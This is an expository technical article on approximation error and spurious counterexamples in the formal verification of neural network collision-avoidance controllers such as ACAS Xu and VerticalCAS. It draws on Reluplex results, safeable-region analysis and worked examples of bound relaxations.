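# Approximation error and spurious counterexamples in the formal verification of neural network controllers

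## Neural network controllers, decision boundaries and formal verification

A neural network controller is a neural network that takes the measured state of a system, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and returns an action. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that the controller meets a stated requirement for every input in a region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. If the proof fails, the verifier may return a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the requirement.

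Verifiers often return counterexamples close to the inputs where a controller changes from one action to another, and many of these reveal no danger. Some come from the simplified description of the network that the verifier uses, and do not occur in the network itself. Others do occur, but only because the requirement sets an exact point for the change of action and the network makes the change slightly to one side. An engineer who cannot tell these harmless counterexamples from real faults will either retrain a good network unnecessarily or accept a real fault.

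### Scores, units and boundaries

In these controllers, the network computes a score for each available action, and a fixed rule selects the action with the best score. In aircraft collision avoidance, which supplies most of the worked examples, the actions are advisories such as "climb", "strong left" or "clear of conflict", which requires no manoeuvre. Papers differ on whether the best score is the highest or the lowest. From here on, the best score is the highest, except in the ACAS Xu networks, where it is the lowest.

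Each hidden unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last operation, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer computes weighted sums without applying the ReLU. For any fixed choice of which units are positive and which are zero, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so the network as a whole is continuous and piecewise linear.

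Now take two actions, climb and descend, and call the difference between their scores at input x the margin:

m(x) = Q(x, climb) − Q(x, descend).

The controller ranks climbing above descending where m is positive, and descending above climbing where m is negative. If no other action ranks above these two, the set where m(x) = 0 is the decision boundary. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses the same definition for networks with two classes. The scores vary continuously with the input, so the margin must pass through zero to change sign, and it stays small near the boundary. The action changes abruptly, however, and a one-foot difference in altitude can switch it from "climb" to "descend".

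### From a table of scores to a network

A collision avoidance network is usually trained to imitate an older controller, called its reference policy. For ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems, the reference policy is a table of scores. The family includes ACAS Xa, which gives vertical advisories to large crewed aircraft, and ACAS Xu, whose horizontal logic gives turn advisories to uncrewed aircraft.

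Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out how such a table comes about. The designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process. That means a list of states (for vertical advisories: altitude difference, the two climb rates, the time until horizontal separation is gone, the previous advisory), a list of actions, a reward R for each action in each state, and probabilities T for the state that comes next. The reward penalises near midair collisions, but also needless alerts and reversals of direction. Dynamic programming then fills in the table. All scores start at zero, and the program repeats the Bellman update until they settle:

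Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

The sum is over the possible next states s′, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the process converge. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the future reward if the system acts optimally from then on.

The ACAS Xu table pairs 120 million states with five actions. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that it originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, and still more than 2 GB after they dropped states in regions where the scores vary smoothly. That is a lot for certified avionics hardware. They replaced the table with a network of about 600,000 parameters that takes up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the reduced table's size. The compression was greater still for VerticalCAS, an open-source system that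 Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa. Its networks take up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

The other 5.1% arises because small errors in the scores can move the boundary at which the best-score rule switches actions. Suppose the network's margin is the table's margin plus an error e. The network's boundary lies where the table's margin equals −e instead of zero. If the table's margin grows by g for every foot of altitude, the boundary moves by about |e|/g feet. In a hypothetical case, an error of 0.5 and a slope of 0.01 per foot move it by 50 feet. Where two actions are nearly equally good over a wide band of states, g is tiny, so even a very accurate network can place the boundary far from the table's.

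If every network score is within η of the table's score, the network can only choose an action that the table rates within 2η of the best. When η is small, the two therefore differ only in choosing among actions that the table scores almost equally. But training reduces the average error over sampled states, which does not guarantee that the error is at most η in every state.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues found that the best and second-best scores lie close together in many states, and that a network trained on ordinary squared error matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. They switched to an asymmetric loss function, which penalizes errors more when they make the best action look worse or another action look better, and agreement on turns rose to 90–94%. The network's best action still differed from the table's in 2.07% of all the table's states.

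It is not obvious that the 2.07% is a defect, because the table has artefacts of its own. It holds scores only at grid points, and nearest-neighbour lookup gives its boundaries a staircase shape that the network smooths out. In about 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each one was, the probability of a near midair collision was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network. This shows that a network can depart from its reference policy without performing worse, although the encounter set concentrated on near misses, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic.

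### The verification query

Simulation leaves gaps between the tested points, however many encounters it includes. Verification is meant to cover those gaps, but the requirement must first be stated precisely. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) splits the requirement into a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. In a toy example from the book, the program r = x + 1 must return r ≤ 1 for every x ≤ 0.1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so 0.1 is a counterexample.

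A verification query specifies an input region and a forbidden output, and the verifier searches the region for an input that produces that output. The desired verdict is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which means that no such input exists and the requirement holds. A verdict of SAT means that such an input exists, and this input is the counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that specification files in the annual competition for these tools likewise define what would count as a counterexample. A verifier can also give up or run out of time, leaving the requirement neither proved nor disproved.

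A sound verifier never certifies a false requirement, and a complete one always reaches the right verdict given enough time. Albarghouthi also applies these terms to the logical formula that represents the network inside the verifier. The formula is sound if it captures all of the network's behaviour and complete if it adds none. If it does add behaviour, an input–output pair that the network never produces can satisfy it, and the verifier may report a violation that does not exist.

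The classic case is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented a verifier of the same name for ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu. By then, 45 small networks had replaced the single large network, with one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLU units and five output scores. A verifier that splits on whether each unit is positive or at zero must check 2³⁰⁰ cases in the worst case. Reluplex delays splitting, and in practice it had to split on only a fraction of the units.

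One of their ten properties, φ₃, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and closing. The input region is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, so almost exactly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's speed at least 960

The forbidden output is one in which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score, which wins. Reluplex returned UNSAT on all 42 networks to which the property applied, in a total of just under eight hours. Subject to a caveat about rounding, this proves that none of the infinitely many inputs in a box with hand-picked edges produces the forbidden output. The 1,800-foot limit has no physical significance, and the proof does not cover an intruder at 1,801 feet.

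Two other properties failed for different reasons, although the solver returned SAT for both. Property φ₂ required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring action when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexamples were real, but the requirement was too strict. Property φ₈ allowed only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in a certain region, and the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the remedy was retraining.

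The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard benchmark. The 2026 competition included 186 queries on them and allowed 116 seconds for each. In 2017, Reluplex took more than four and a half days of computing to check a single property, φ₁, on 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

### One decision or a whole encounter

Each of these properties constrains a single decision by stating that the network must not output a particular advisory for a given input. A collision avoidance system makes a new decision about once a second, and the aircraft moves between decisions. Julian and Kochenderfer call the input–output properties "only sanity checks" because they do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart over time. To guarantee that, the analysis has to include the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the system it steers.

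Their own study, which assumed that a pilot may respond up to three seconds late, gives an example. An intruder is just above the aircraft, and the network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The aircraft ends up above the intruder, and the network reverses its advice. Each advisory looks reasonable on its own, but repeated reversals of this kind made a near midair collision possible in their analysis.

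A controller can also break a single-decision requirement and remain safe in the closed loop, for example because it issues "climb" one second late in a state where one second makes no difference. For boundary cases, this matters more than the reverse. A single-decision requirement can take the aircraft's motion into account. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) does this with "safeable" advisories, after which a collision can still be avoided by that advisory or a later one. Such requirements are informative about safety, but they too have sharp boundaries.

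### What "approximation error" can mean

Several different gaps go by the name "approximation error", and they have different remedies.

The 94.9% figure reflects the gap between the network and its reference policy. This gap is a property of the network and does not depend on the tool used to analyse it.

To save time, many verifiers replace the network with an over-approximation, a simpler description that includes everything the network can do and possibly more. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) states that if the over-approximation meets the requirement, so does the network, but if it does not, the alarm may be false. Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop method also over-approximates deliberately. It cuts the input space into cells, finds every advisory that occurs somewhere in a cell, and assumes that any of them could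 occur anywhere in it. This assumption introduces error in cells that straddle a decision boundary, so when the method reports that a collision is reachable, this does not prove that the real system is unsafe.

Every closed-loop proof also depends on a model of the physical system, including equations of motion and limits on how pilots and intruders behave. Julian and Kochenderfer could widen the assumed range of the pilot's acceleration by 5 feet per second squared in each direction and still prove VerticalCAS safe, but the proof failed at 6. The proof does not cover pilots who respond outside the assumed range, so an error in the model can hide a danger, which a sound over-approximation of the network cannot do. Model error can also show a danger that does not exist. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports a crash in a simulation that advanced the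 cars in coarse time steps, and the crash disappeared with finer steps.

Rounding is another source of error, and it too can either create a spurious counterexample or hide a real one. Most verifiers are designed for exact real numbers, but the software computes with a limited number of digits. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound but ran it in floating-point arithmetic for speed. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations when it passed 10⁻⁶, which they said raises confidence without guaranteeing soundness. Rounding is still a problem. Ladner and colleagues point out that an input extremely close to the edge of a property can count as a violation or not depending on numerical details of how the network runs.

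### False counterexamples and boundary counterexamples

A false counterexample is a violation that the actual network or system does not exhibit. It can result from loose approximation in the verifier, a crude physical model, or rounding. A boundary counterexample is a real violation, in which the network chooses the forbidden action because its decision boundary is slightly away from the required one. This happens when some error remains after training and the requirement allows none.

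The literature uses "spurious" for two kinds of counterexample, so readers need to find out which check was run. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the word in its narrow technical sense, for a point that violates the requirement only in the verifier's relaxed version of the network. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a counterexample is spurious if a simulation of the full system started from it never enters the unsafe set.

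The two get confused partly because both appear near decision boundaries, where the margin is small. A verifier that slightly underestimates the margin can still complete its proof where the margin is large, but not where it is close to zero. Likewise, a small error in the scores changes the action only where the competing scores were nearly equal. The verifier stress tests mentioned above use the first effect by placing the input region a known distance from the boundary and shrinking that distance to make the proof harder.

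More computation or a tighter approximation of the network can eliminate a false counterexample, but neither can eliminate a boundary counterexample, because the network really behaves that way. Further training may move a boundary counterexample without eliminating it.

A counterexample may also show a real fault in the controller. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), a closed-loop study of vertical collision avoidance, describes a network that told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then advised a descent at the same rate, which was unsafe. The verifier returns the same kind of raw output for harmful and harmless cases, an input and an advisory that the requirement forbids. A boundary counterexample can be called harmless only if the motion of the two aircraft is shown to keep them from colliding.

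## Why a network cannot switch actions at an exact point

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Sharma, Jeannin and Kochenderfer, 2019) checked a set of VerticalCAS networks against a stricter requirement than the sanity checks on ACAS Xu. Whenever at least one advisory still leaves a way to avoid a collision, the network must give such an advisory. Reluplex found thousands of inputs that violated this requirement, many of them where the network switches from "climb" to "descend". How much these counterexamples matter depends on how the paper determines which advisories leave a way to avoid a collision, because that calculation is deliberately pessimistic.

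The system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has six hidden layers of 45 units. Below, h is the intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft (the one carrying the system), and τ is the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

### Safe regions

A near midair collision occurs when the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the own aircraft. The intruder must therefore stay out of a flat cylinder around the own aircraft, known in the literature as the puck.

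Whether an advisory keeps the intruder out depends on how the pilot flies. A pilot who hears "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" may respond gently or hard. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, dealt with this by tracing the slowest response that still counts as compliance, which they called the nominal trajectory. The aircraft accelerates upwards at the minimum rate a until it reaches the target climb rate u, and then holds u. If it starts with climb rate v, its height gain after t seconds is

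vt + ½at², until it reaches the target rate at t = (u − v)/a;

ut − (u − v)²/(2a), after that.

Every compliant flight path lies on or above this curve. An intruder that stays more than 100 feet below the curve is therefore safe however fast the pilot climbs, and these positions make up the safe region for "climb". An intruder above the curve has no such guarantee, because the advisory sets no upper limit on the climb. For "descend", the directions are reversed, so the safe region lies more than 100 feet above the corresponding curve.

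At the minimum acceleration of a quarter of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared), an own aircraft in level flight reaches the target climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It then gains 25 feet every second and is 100 feet up after about 5.6 seconds. "Climb" is therefore safe if a level-flying intruder at the same altitude is more than about 5.6 seconds away. If the intruder is closer, "climb" is unsafe unless a stronger advisory follows.

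The networks receive τ but not the closing speed, which determines how long the aircraft remain within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The 2019 study assumed the worst case, a closing speed close to zero, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation after losing it. The intruder must therefore be at a safe altitude from time τ onward. This assumption covers every real closing speed, but it also classifies as unsafe some positions that would be safe if the intruder crossed quickly.

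### Safeable regions

A real encounter usually involves several advisories. Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the ACAS X table and found that at about 15 billion of the 649 billion grid points, the table gave an unsafe advisory although a safe one existed. The ACAS X designers regarded such cases as false alarms. Early in an encounter, the system deliberately gives a mild advisory or none, to avoid bothering the pilot, and issues a stronger one later if necessary.

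Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, responded with the weaker safeable condition, which also counts corrections that later advisories can still make. To test whether "climb" is safeable, they take the lowest and highest positions the aircraft could reach by the next decision, depending on how the pilot complies. From the lowest position they continue with the strongest climb available, and from the highest with the strongest descent. If either continuation is guaranteed to clear the intruder, "climb" is safeable. In the level-flight example, strengthening the climb to 2,500 feet per minute after one second cuts the time needed to gain 100 feet from 5.6 to about 4.6 seconds.

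The "clear of conflict" (COC) advisory needs separate treatment because it gives the pilot no direction. In the 2015 analysis, the aircraft may accelerate either way until the pilot responds to the next advisory, and then it accelerates as hard as possible in the other direction. Jeannin and colleagues treated every intruder in the area enclosed by the two extreme paths as unsafe. They warned that their regions might be overly conservative, "in particular for the COC advisory".

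With the safeable condition, the number of grid points where the table failed fell from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration. Some of these failures look serious. In one, the two aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, and the table tells the pilot to maintain the descent. The strongest descent available afterwards cannot avoid the intruder, but an immediate climb would have.

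The table in that comparison violated the safeable requirement without any neural network involved, so a network that reproduced such a table exactly would violate it too. A counterexample in a network may therefore come from its reference policy, in which case training the network to match the table more closely would not remove it.

### Preparing the regions for Reluplex

For each advisory, the 2019 study checked the states in which that advisory is unsafeable but another one is safeable. It left out the states in which no advisory is safeable, since no choice by the network could satisfy the requirement there.

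The edges of these regions are partly parabolas and shift with the own aircraft's climb rate, but Reluplex accepts only linear constraints. The researchers therefore divided the climb rates from −100 to 100 feet per second into 100 ranges of 2 feet per second each, and drew each region for the worst climb rate in its range. They replaced the curves with chords or tangents, whichever made the unsafeable region larger. Then they cut the result into slices, each bounded by a lower and an upper limit on τ and by one straight line above and one below. For every slice, Reluplex searched for an input on which the unsafeable advisory gets the highest score.

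Only the requirement is approximated here. Reluplex analyses the network itself, so, rounding aside, any input it returns produces the advisory in question. But that input may lie in the strip between the true unsafeable region and the enlarged one, where the advisory is safeable. The strip is not negligible, because for a climb from level flight, a difference of 2 feet per second in the initial climb rate shifts the later part of the nominal trajectory by about 6 feet.

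### What Reluplex found

The researchers ran 42,032 queries, with one second between decisions, in 11 hours on nine threads. Reluplex returned a counterexample for 3,957 of them, or 9.41% (the paper prints 9.14%, apparently with two digits swapped). In about two thirds of the counterexamples, 2,605, the network gave "clear of conflict". Strengthened climbs and descents accounted for 921, ordinary climbs and descents for 340, and "do not climb" or "do not descend" for the remaining 91.

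These figures count the slices in which Reluplex found a violation. Reluplex stops at the first violation it finds in a slice, so a slice that is unsafe throughout and a slice with a violation a few inches wide each add one to the total. The inputs it returns are also not representative. When plotted, the counterexamples formed vertical stripes, which the researchers attributed to Reluplex's tendency to return points on the edge of a region. A counterexample on the edge of a slice is therefore weak evidence that the violation is confined to the edge.

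Some of the failures were real faults. In one case the paper illustrates, the intruder is close in both time and altitude, and the network gives "clear of conflict" across a large area that overlaps the unsafeable region, so the pilot hears no alert even though a collision is imminent. The researchers suggested changing both the policy and the network to discourage the advisory there. The 2,605 cases are not necessarily all equally bad, because the test for "clear of conflict" is cautious, and the paper does not separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

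Faults also occur among the other advisories. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* reports an exact check of VerticalCAS networks of the same size for intruders in level flight, excluding "clear of conflict". The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate counterexample regions. The switch mentioned earlier, from a climb to an equally steep descent, comes from this check and leads to a near midair collision six seconds later.

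### The control experiment

Could the straight segments have produced the counterexamples? The researchers tested this on the network that follows "clear of conflict", with another 143,048 queries. They used segments that covered 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds of τ. For each length they tried one version that enlarged the unsafeable region and one that shrank it, and they kept the number of slices the same throughout. Every version gave 1,476 counterexamples. (The main run had found 456 for the same previous advisory. The difference presumably comes from finer slicing, which is another reason not to read the totals as a number of faults.)

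The shrunken versions are more informative because they lie inside the curved region, so the straight segments cannot have caused any counterexample found there. The number of counterexamples also did not fall as the segments became shorter, as it should have if the segments were an important cause. The researchers' explanation is that most counterexamples lie along parts of the boundary that were already straight.

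The experiment changed only the segments, so other approximations may still have produced false counterexamples, such as the 2-foot-per-second climb-rate ranges and the assumption that the intruder never leaves horizontally. The experiment also did not cover the other eight networks. For one of those, the network that follows "do not climb", linear approximation did give false counterexamples in the exact analysis of level-flying intruders, a related check that used safe instead of safeable regions. Only an exact test of each counterexample region showed that this network was safe.

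### Where two forbidden regions meet

The remaining counterexamples have a different cause. The researchers reported that many lay on the boundary between two advisories, but did not say how many. Their example is a state where the unsafeable regions for "climb" and "descend" touch at a single point.

The level-flight encounter shows how such a point arises. Suppose the intruder also flies level, and the only choices are "climb" and "descend" at 1,500 feet per minute, each followed to the end. With more than 5.6 seconds left, both advisories are safe in a band of altitudes around h = 0, so the network may switch from one to the other anywhere in that band. With less than 5.6 seconds left, neither advisory is safe in a band of altitudes. The check leaves those states out, so the network may switch anywhere there too. Both bands shrink to nothing at 5.6 seconds. At that moment, "climb" is unsafe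 for any intruder above the own aircraft and "descend" is unsafe for any intruder below, so the network has to switch at exactly h = 0.

Stronger follow-up advisories move this point earlier or later but don't remove it. In the VerticalCAS example, no third advisory was safeable around the meeting point, so selecting another advisory would not have avoided the problem. The network's decision boundary had to pass through one exact point in the state space, but it was "a little off".

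Suppose that the network switches at h = 3 feet, so it advises "climb" whenever h is below 3. This is correct for an intruder below the own aircraft, where h is negative, because the requirement forbids "descend" there. But the requirement also forbids "climb" for every h above 0, so every h between 0 and 3 feet is a counterexample. If the network switched at −3 feet instead, it would wrongly advise "descend" towards intruders up to 3 feet below. Engineers often deal with uncertainty by erring on the cautious side, but here an error in either direction violates the requirement.

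Reducing the network's error shortens the interval but does not eliminate it. Suppose the network's margin near the switch is 0.01 × (3 − h). At h = 0 the margin should be zero but is 0.03, and the network switches at 3 feet instead of 0. If further training cuts this error to 0.003, the network switches at 0.3 feet, and if the error falls to 0.0003, it switches at 0.03 feet, about a third of an inch. A complete verifier with exact arithmetic returns a counterexample in all three cases, even though the error in the last is a hundredth of that in the first.

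When τ also varies, violations occur only near the critical moment. The two bands widen by 25 feet on each side of h = 0 for every second before or after that moment, so an error of 3 feet causes violations for 0.12 seconds on either side of it. On a plot of altitude against time, the counterexamples fill a triangle 3 feet high and 0.24 seconds wide. Halving the error cuts the triangle's area to a quarter, but some counterexamples remain unless the error is zero.

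Recent networks still leave errors of this kind. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared many network designs for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, and the best ones reproduced at least 97% of the table. A small lookup table holds the correct advisory for every entry the network gets wrong, so the combined system matches the original table at every grid point. This guarantee does not cover the space between grid points. If the points are 50 feet apart, a network that switches at 3 feet can match the table at all of them and still break the requirement between 0 and 3 feet.

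### The general argument

The same difficulty arises for any controller that picks the action with the best score from a continuous network. Suppose a requirement forbids action A on one side of a point p and action B on the other, right up to p, and allows no third action nearby. Let m(x) be the margin of A over B. To meet the requirement, m must not be positive where A is forbidden or negative where B is forbidden. Since m is continuous, m(p) must be exactly zero.

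Adding a small nonzero number δ to the constant in the output unit for A changes the margin at p to δ, which breaks the requirement however small δ is. So for any given values of the other weights, only one value of this constant works. Weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution would meet the condition with probability zero. Training is not a random draw, but it does not optimize for this condition either. It reduces an average error over table entries, p generally falls between those entries, and training stops when the error is small.

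A network has thousands of weights, so some choice of them may satisfy this single equation. A designer could also build the solution in by applying the "climb" function to a mirror image of the encounter to score "descend". The two scores would then tie automatically at h = 0 in level flight.

The meeting point, however, changes with the own aircraft's climb rate. In the simplified encounter, the two nominal trajectories give a meeting point of h = (u/a)v, or 3.1 feet for every foot per second of climb rate. An aircraft climbing at 10 feet per second must switch at exactly 31 feet, and one climbing at 20 feet per second must switch at exactly 62. So m must be zero along a whole curve, with one point for each climb rate. If the intruder may climb or descend as well, the curve becomes a surface. In the simplified encounter, the altitude is proportional to the climb rate, so one could still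 construct a suitable network by hand. With nine advisories and follow-ups of different strengths, there is no reason to expect such a simple rule.

The way the 2019 study prepared its queries makes this harder. Within each range of climb rates, the edges of the forbidden regions stay fixed, while the network's boundary shifts with the climb rate. At the end of the range, the edges jump. A network that followed the true meeting points exactly could therefore still violate the version of the requirement that Reluplex checked.

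Some requirements forbid A everywhere on one side of a surface and B everywhere on the other, so the network must switch exactly on that surface. One example is the requirement that the network agree with another controller on every input. The margin of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, except where two scores tie over a whole region. If the required surface is curved, no choice of weights puts the boundary exactly on it.

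Controllers that output a number instead of choosing from a list face a related problem. Suppose that an aircraft can avoid an intruder only by accelerating hard enough either upwards or downwards. If a continuous network's output changes from a safe upward acceleration to a safe downward one as the intruder's altitude changes, it must pass through the unsafe values in between, whatever the network's weights.

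In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues checked a controller of this type on a simplified two-dimensional encounter. They divided the state space into 23.2 million small cubes and identified 185,000 as critical, meaning that the choice of acceleration there decides whether the aircraft can still avoid the intruder. They could prove only 21,400 of the critical cubes safe, and over 90% of the others contained a counterexample. Some of these failures may occur because the network's output has to pass through unsafe values when it switches between actions. Others are likely due to bad decisions, because the network was very small, with two hidden layers of 16 units.

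### Are these counterexamples "spurious"?

Julian, Sharma, Jeannin and Kochenderfer concluded that requiring a network to switch at an exact point is too strict. They were exploring a relaxed version, safeable2, which focuses on states with at least two safeable advisories, and wondered whether it would eliminate "spurious counterexamples to safe operation". They are right that the requirement is too strict, but "spurious" also implies that the counterexamples reveal no danger, which the paper does not establish.

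An advisory is unsafeable if the calculation cannot rule out a later collision in the worst case. Jeannin and colleagues proved that safeable advisories prevent collisions under their assumptions, but they also describe cases where a collision can be avoided after an unsafeable one. Their method requires a single follow-up, either the strongest climb or the strongest descent, that works for every way the pilot might fly the first advisory. The real system chooses the follow-up later, based on where the aircraft has gone. Sometimes only a descent would avoid a collision on the low flight paths and only a climb would on the high ones. The method then labels the advisory unsafeable, although the system could avoid the intruder every time.

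So an unsafeable advisory may be harmless, but someone has to show that it is. In the 3-foot example, the intruder could be 2 feet above the own aircraft 5.6 seconds before horizontal separation is lost. The network advises "climb". If the pilot complies as slowly as the rules allow, the own aircraft gains 100 feet by the time horizontal separation is lost, which puts it 98 feet above the intruder. This officially counts as a near midair collision because the vertical separation is 2 feet too small.

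A shortfall of 2 feet matters little in practice, and in this encounter a stronger climb one second later would restore the full 100 feet. But the safeable calculation already assumes that stronger climb. At the later meeting point of about 4.6 seconds, the same boundary error produces a similar shortfall, and no stronger advisory is available to correct it.

The size of a boundary error at one decision does not limit the damage over a whole encounter, because the outcome also depends on what the system does next. After it advises a climb, a different one of the nine networks makes the following decision, and that network has boundary errors of its own. If it also advises a climb, the aircraft keep moving apart. If it reverses the advice, the aircraft has wasted a second or more, and the shortfall may grow well beyond the original 3 feet.

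Genin and colleagues found that only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube. This low frequency is reassuring about the average encounter, but it does not prove that critical cubes are harmless, because it does not measure what happens in the encounters that enter one.

Earlier claims of false alarms in ACAS X had better evidence. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of the unsafe grid points into test encounters and ran them on the full system, which resolved many of these encounters with later advisories. The 2019 study reports no such test for the counterexamples at its meeting points. Julian and Kochenderfer later proved a version of VerticalCAS safe in the closed loop. However, their proof covers smaller networks that do not take the intruder's climb rate as an input, so it does not apply to the networks in which Reluplex found these counterexamples.

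## How a verifier's approximation of the network creates false counterexamples

Reluplex analyses the network itself, which is slow, so most verifiers start with a faster check. They calculate limits that the scores cannot exceed anywhere in an input region, and test whether those limits rule out the forbidden action. If the limits are too loose, the check fails even though the network never chooses that action in the region, and the verifier may report an input on which the network behaves correctly.

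### Interval bounds and linear bounds

The input region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The simplest method carries these ranges through the network layer by layer until it has a range for each score. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the lower end of every range with a positive weight and the upper end of every range with a negative weight. For the highest value, it does the opposite. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both ends of a range gives the range of its output.

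These interval bounds are fast and sound, but they don't record which values depend on the same input. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −2 and 2, even though it is always zero. Every unit in a layer depends on the same inputs, so these errors accumulate quickly.

Linear bounds keep more of the dependence. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, and suppose the verifier already knows that z lies between l and u. There are three cases:

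- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the unit is uncertain. Its output lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and on or above the line αz for any slope α from 0 to 1.

*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that in a ReLU network, only uncertain units, whose input z may be negative or positive, introduce error. If z ranges from l = −1 to u = 1, the upper line is 0.5 too high at z = 0. Narrowing the range to [−0.5, 0.5] halves this error, and the error disappears once the range no longer includes zero.

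The verifier then works backwards from the margin. It replaces an uncertain unit with its lower line if increasing the unit's output raises the margin, and with its upper line if increasing it lowers the margin. It repeats this layer by layer until only a linear function of the inputs is left. This function is never above the true margin within the box. Its lowest value is at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients show which one. If this lowest value is positive, the requirement holds throughout the box.

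Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure for control engineers in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Their verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, took first place among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues compared in 2026. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, so the verifier can run it on tens of thousands of boxes at once.

### A bound that fails on a correct network

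Take a controller with a single input x between −1 and 1 and two actions. The first action's score minus the second's is

d(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5x + 0.1.

The requirement is that the first action always wins, so d must stay above zero. For positive x, d equals 0.5x + 0.1, and for negative x it equals −1.5x + 0.1. Its lowest value is 0.1, at x = 0, so the network meets the requirement.

Both ReLU units are uncertain on this range. If the verifier uses slope 0 for both lower lines, it replaces both ReLU terms with 0, leaving −0.5x + 0.1. At x = 1 this gives −0.4, which would mean that the second action wins. But the true value is 0.6, because ReLU(1) is 1 and the bound replaces it with 0. So x = 1 is a false counterexample. The verifier checks this point, where the approximation is worst, even though it is far from the point where the margin is smallest.

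Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. On the right half, x is never negative, so ReLU(x) is x, ReLU(−x) is 0, and the linear bound is exactly 0.5x + 0.1. On the left half, the bound is exactly −1.5x + 0.1. Each expression is at least 0.1 on its half, which completes the proof.

Interval bounds do worse after the same split. On the right half, they combine the lowest value of ReLU(x), at x = 0, with the lowest value of −0.5x, at x = 1, and again give −0.4. The verifier has to keep halving the piece next to zero until it is an eighth wide.

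| Method | Lowest value of d that the bound allows |
|---|---|
| Intervals, no split | −0.4 |
| Linear bounds with slopes 0 and 0, no split | −0.4 |
| Intervals, split at 0 | −0.4 |
| Intervals, five pieces | 0.0375 |
| Linear bounds, split at 0 | 0.1 |
| Linear bounds with slopes 0.5 and 0, no split | 0.1 |

The last row shows that a split is not always necessary. With slope 0.5 for ReLU(x) and slope 0 for ReLU(−x), the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.1 everywhere. Some verifiers use only slopes 0 and 1, and no combination of those gives this bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts the slopes to find good ones.

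Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in whether a verifier reports a false counterexample, depending on how they are written. The function 0.5·ReLU(x) + 1.5·ReLU(−x) + 0.1 equals d(x) for every x, but in this form even plain intervals give the lower bound of 0.1, because no terms have to cancel.

### Why proofs fail near a decision boundary

A verifier can prove that one action scores better than another throughout a box of inputs only if the margin between their scores exceeds the error in the verifier's bound. That margin falls to zero at the decision boundary between the two actions.

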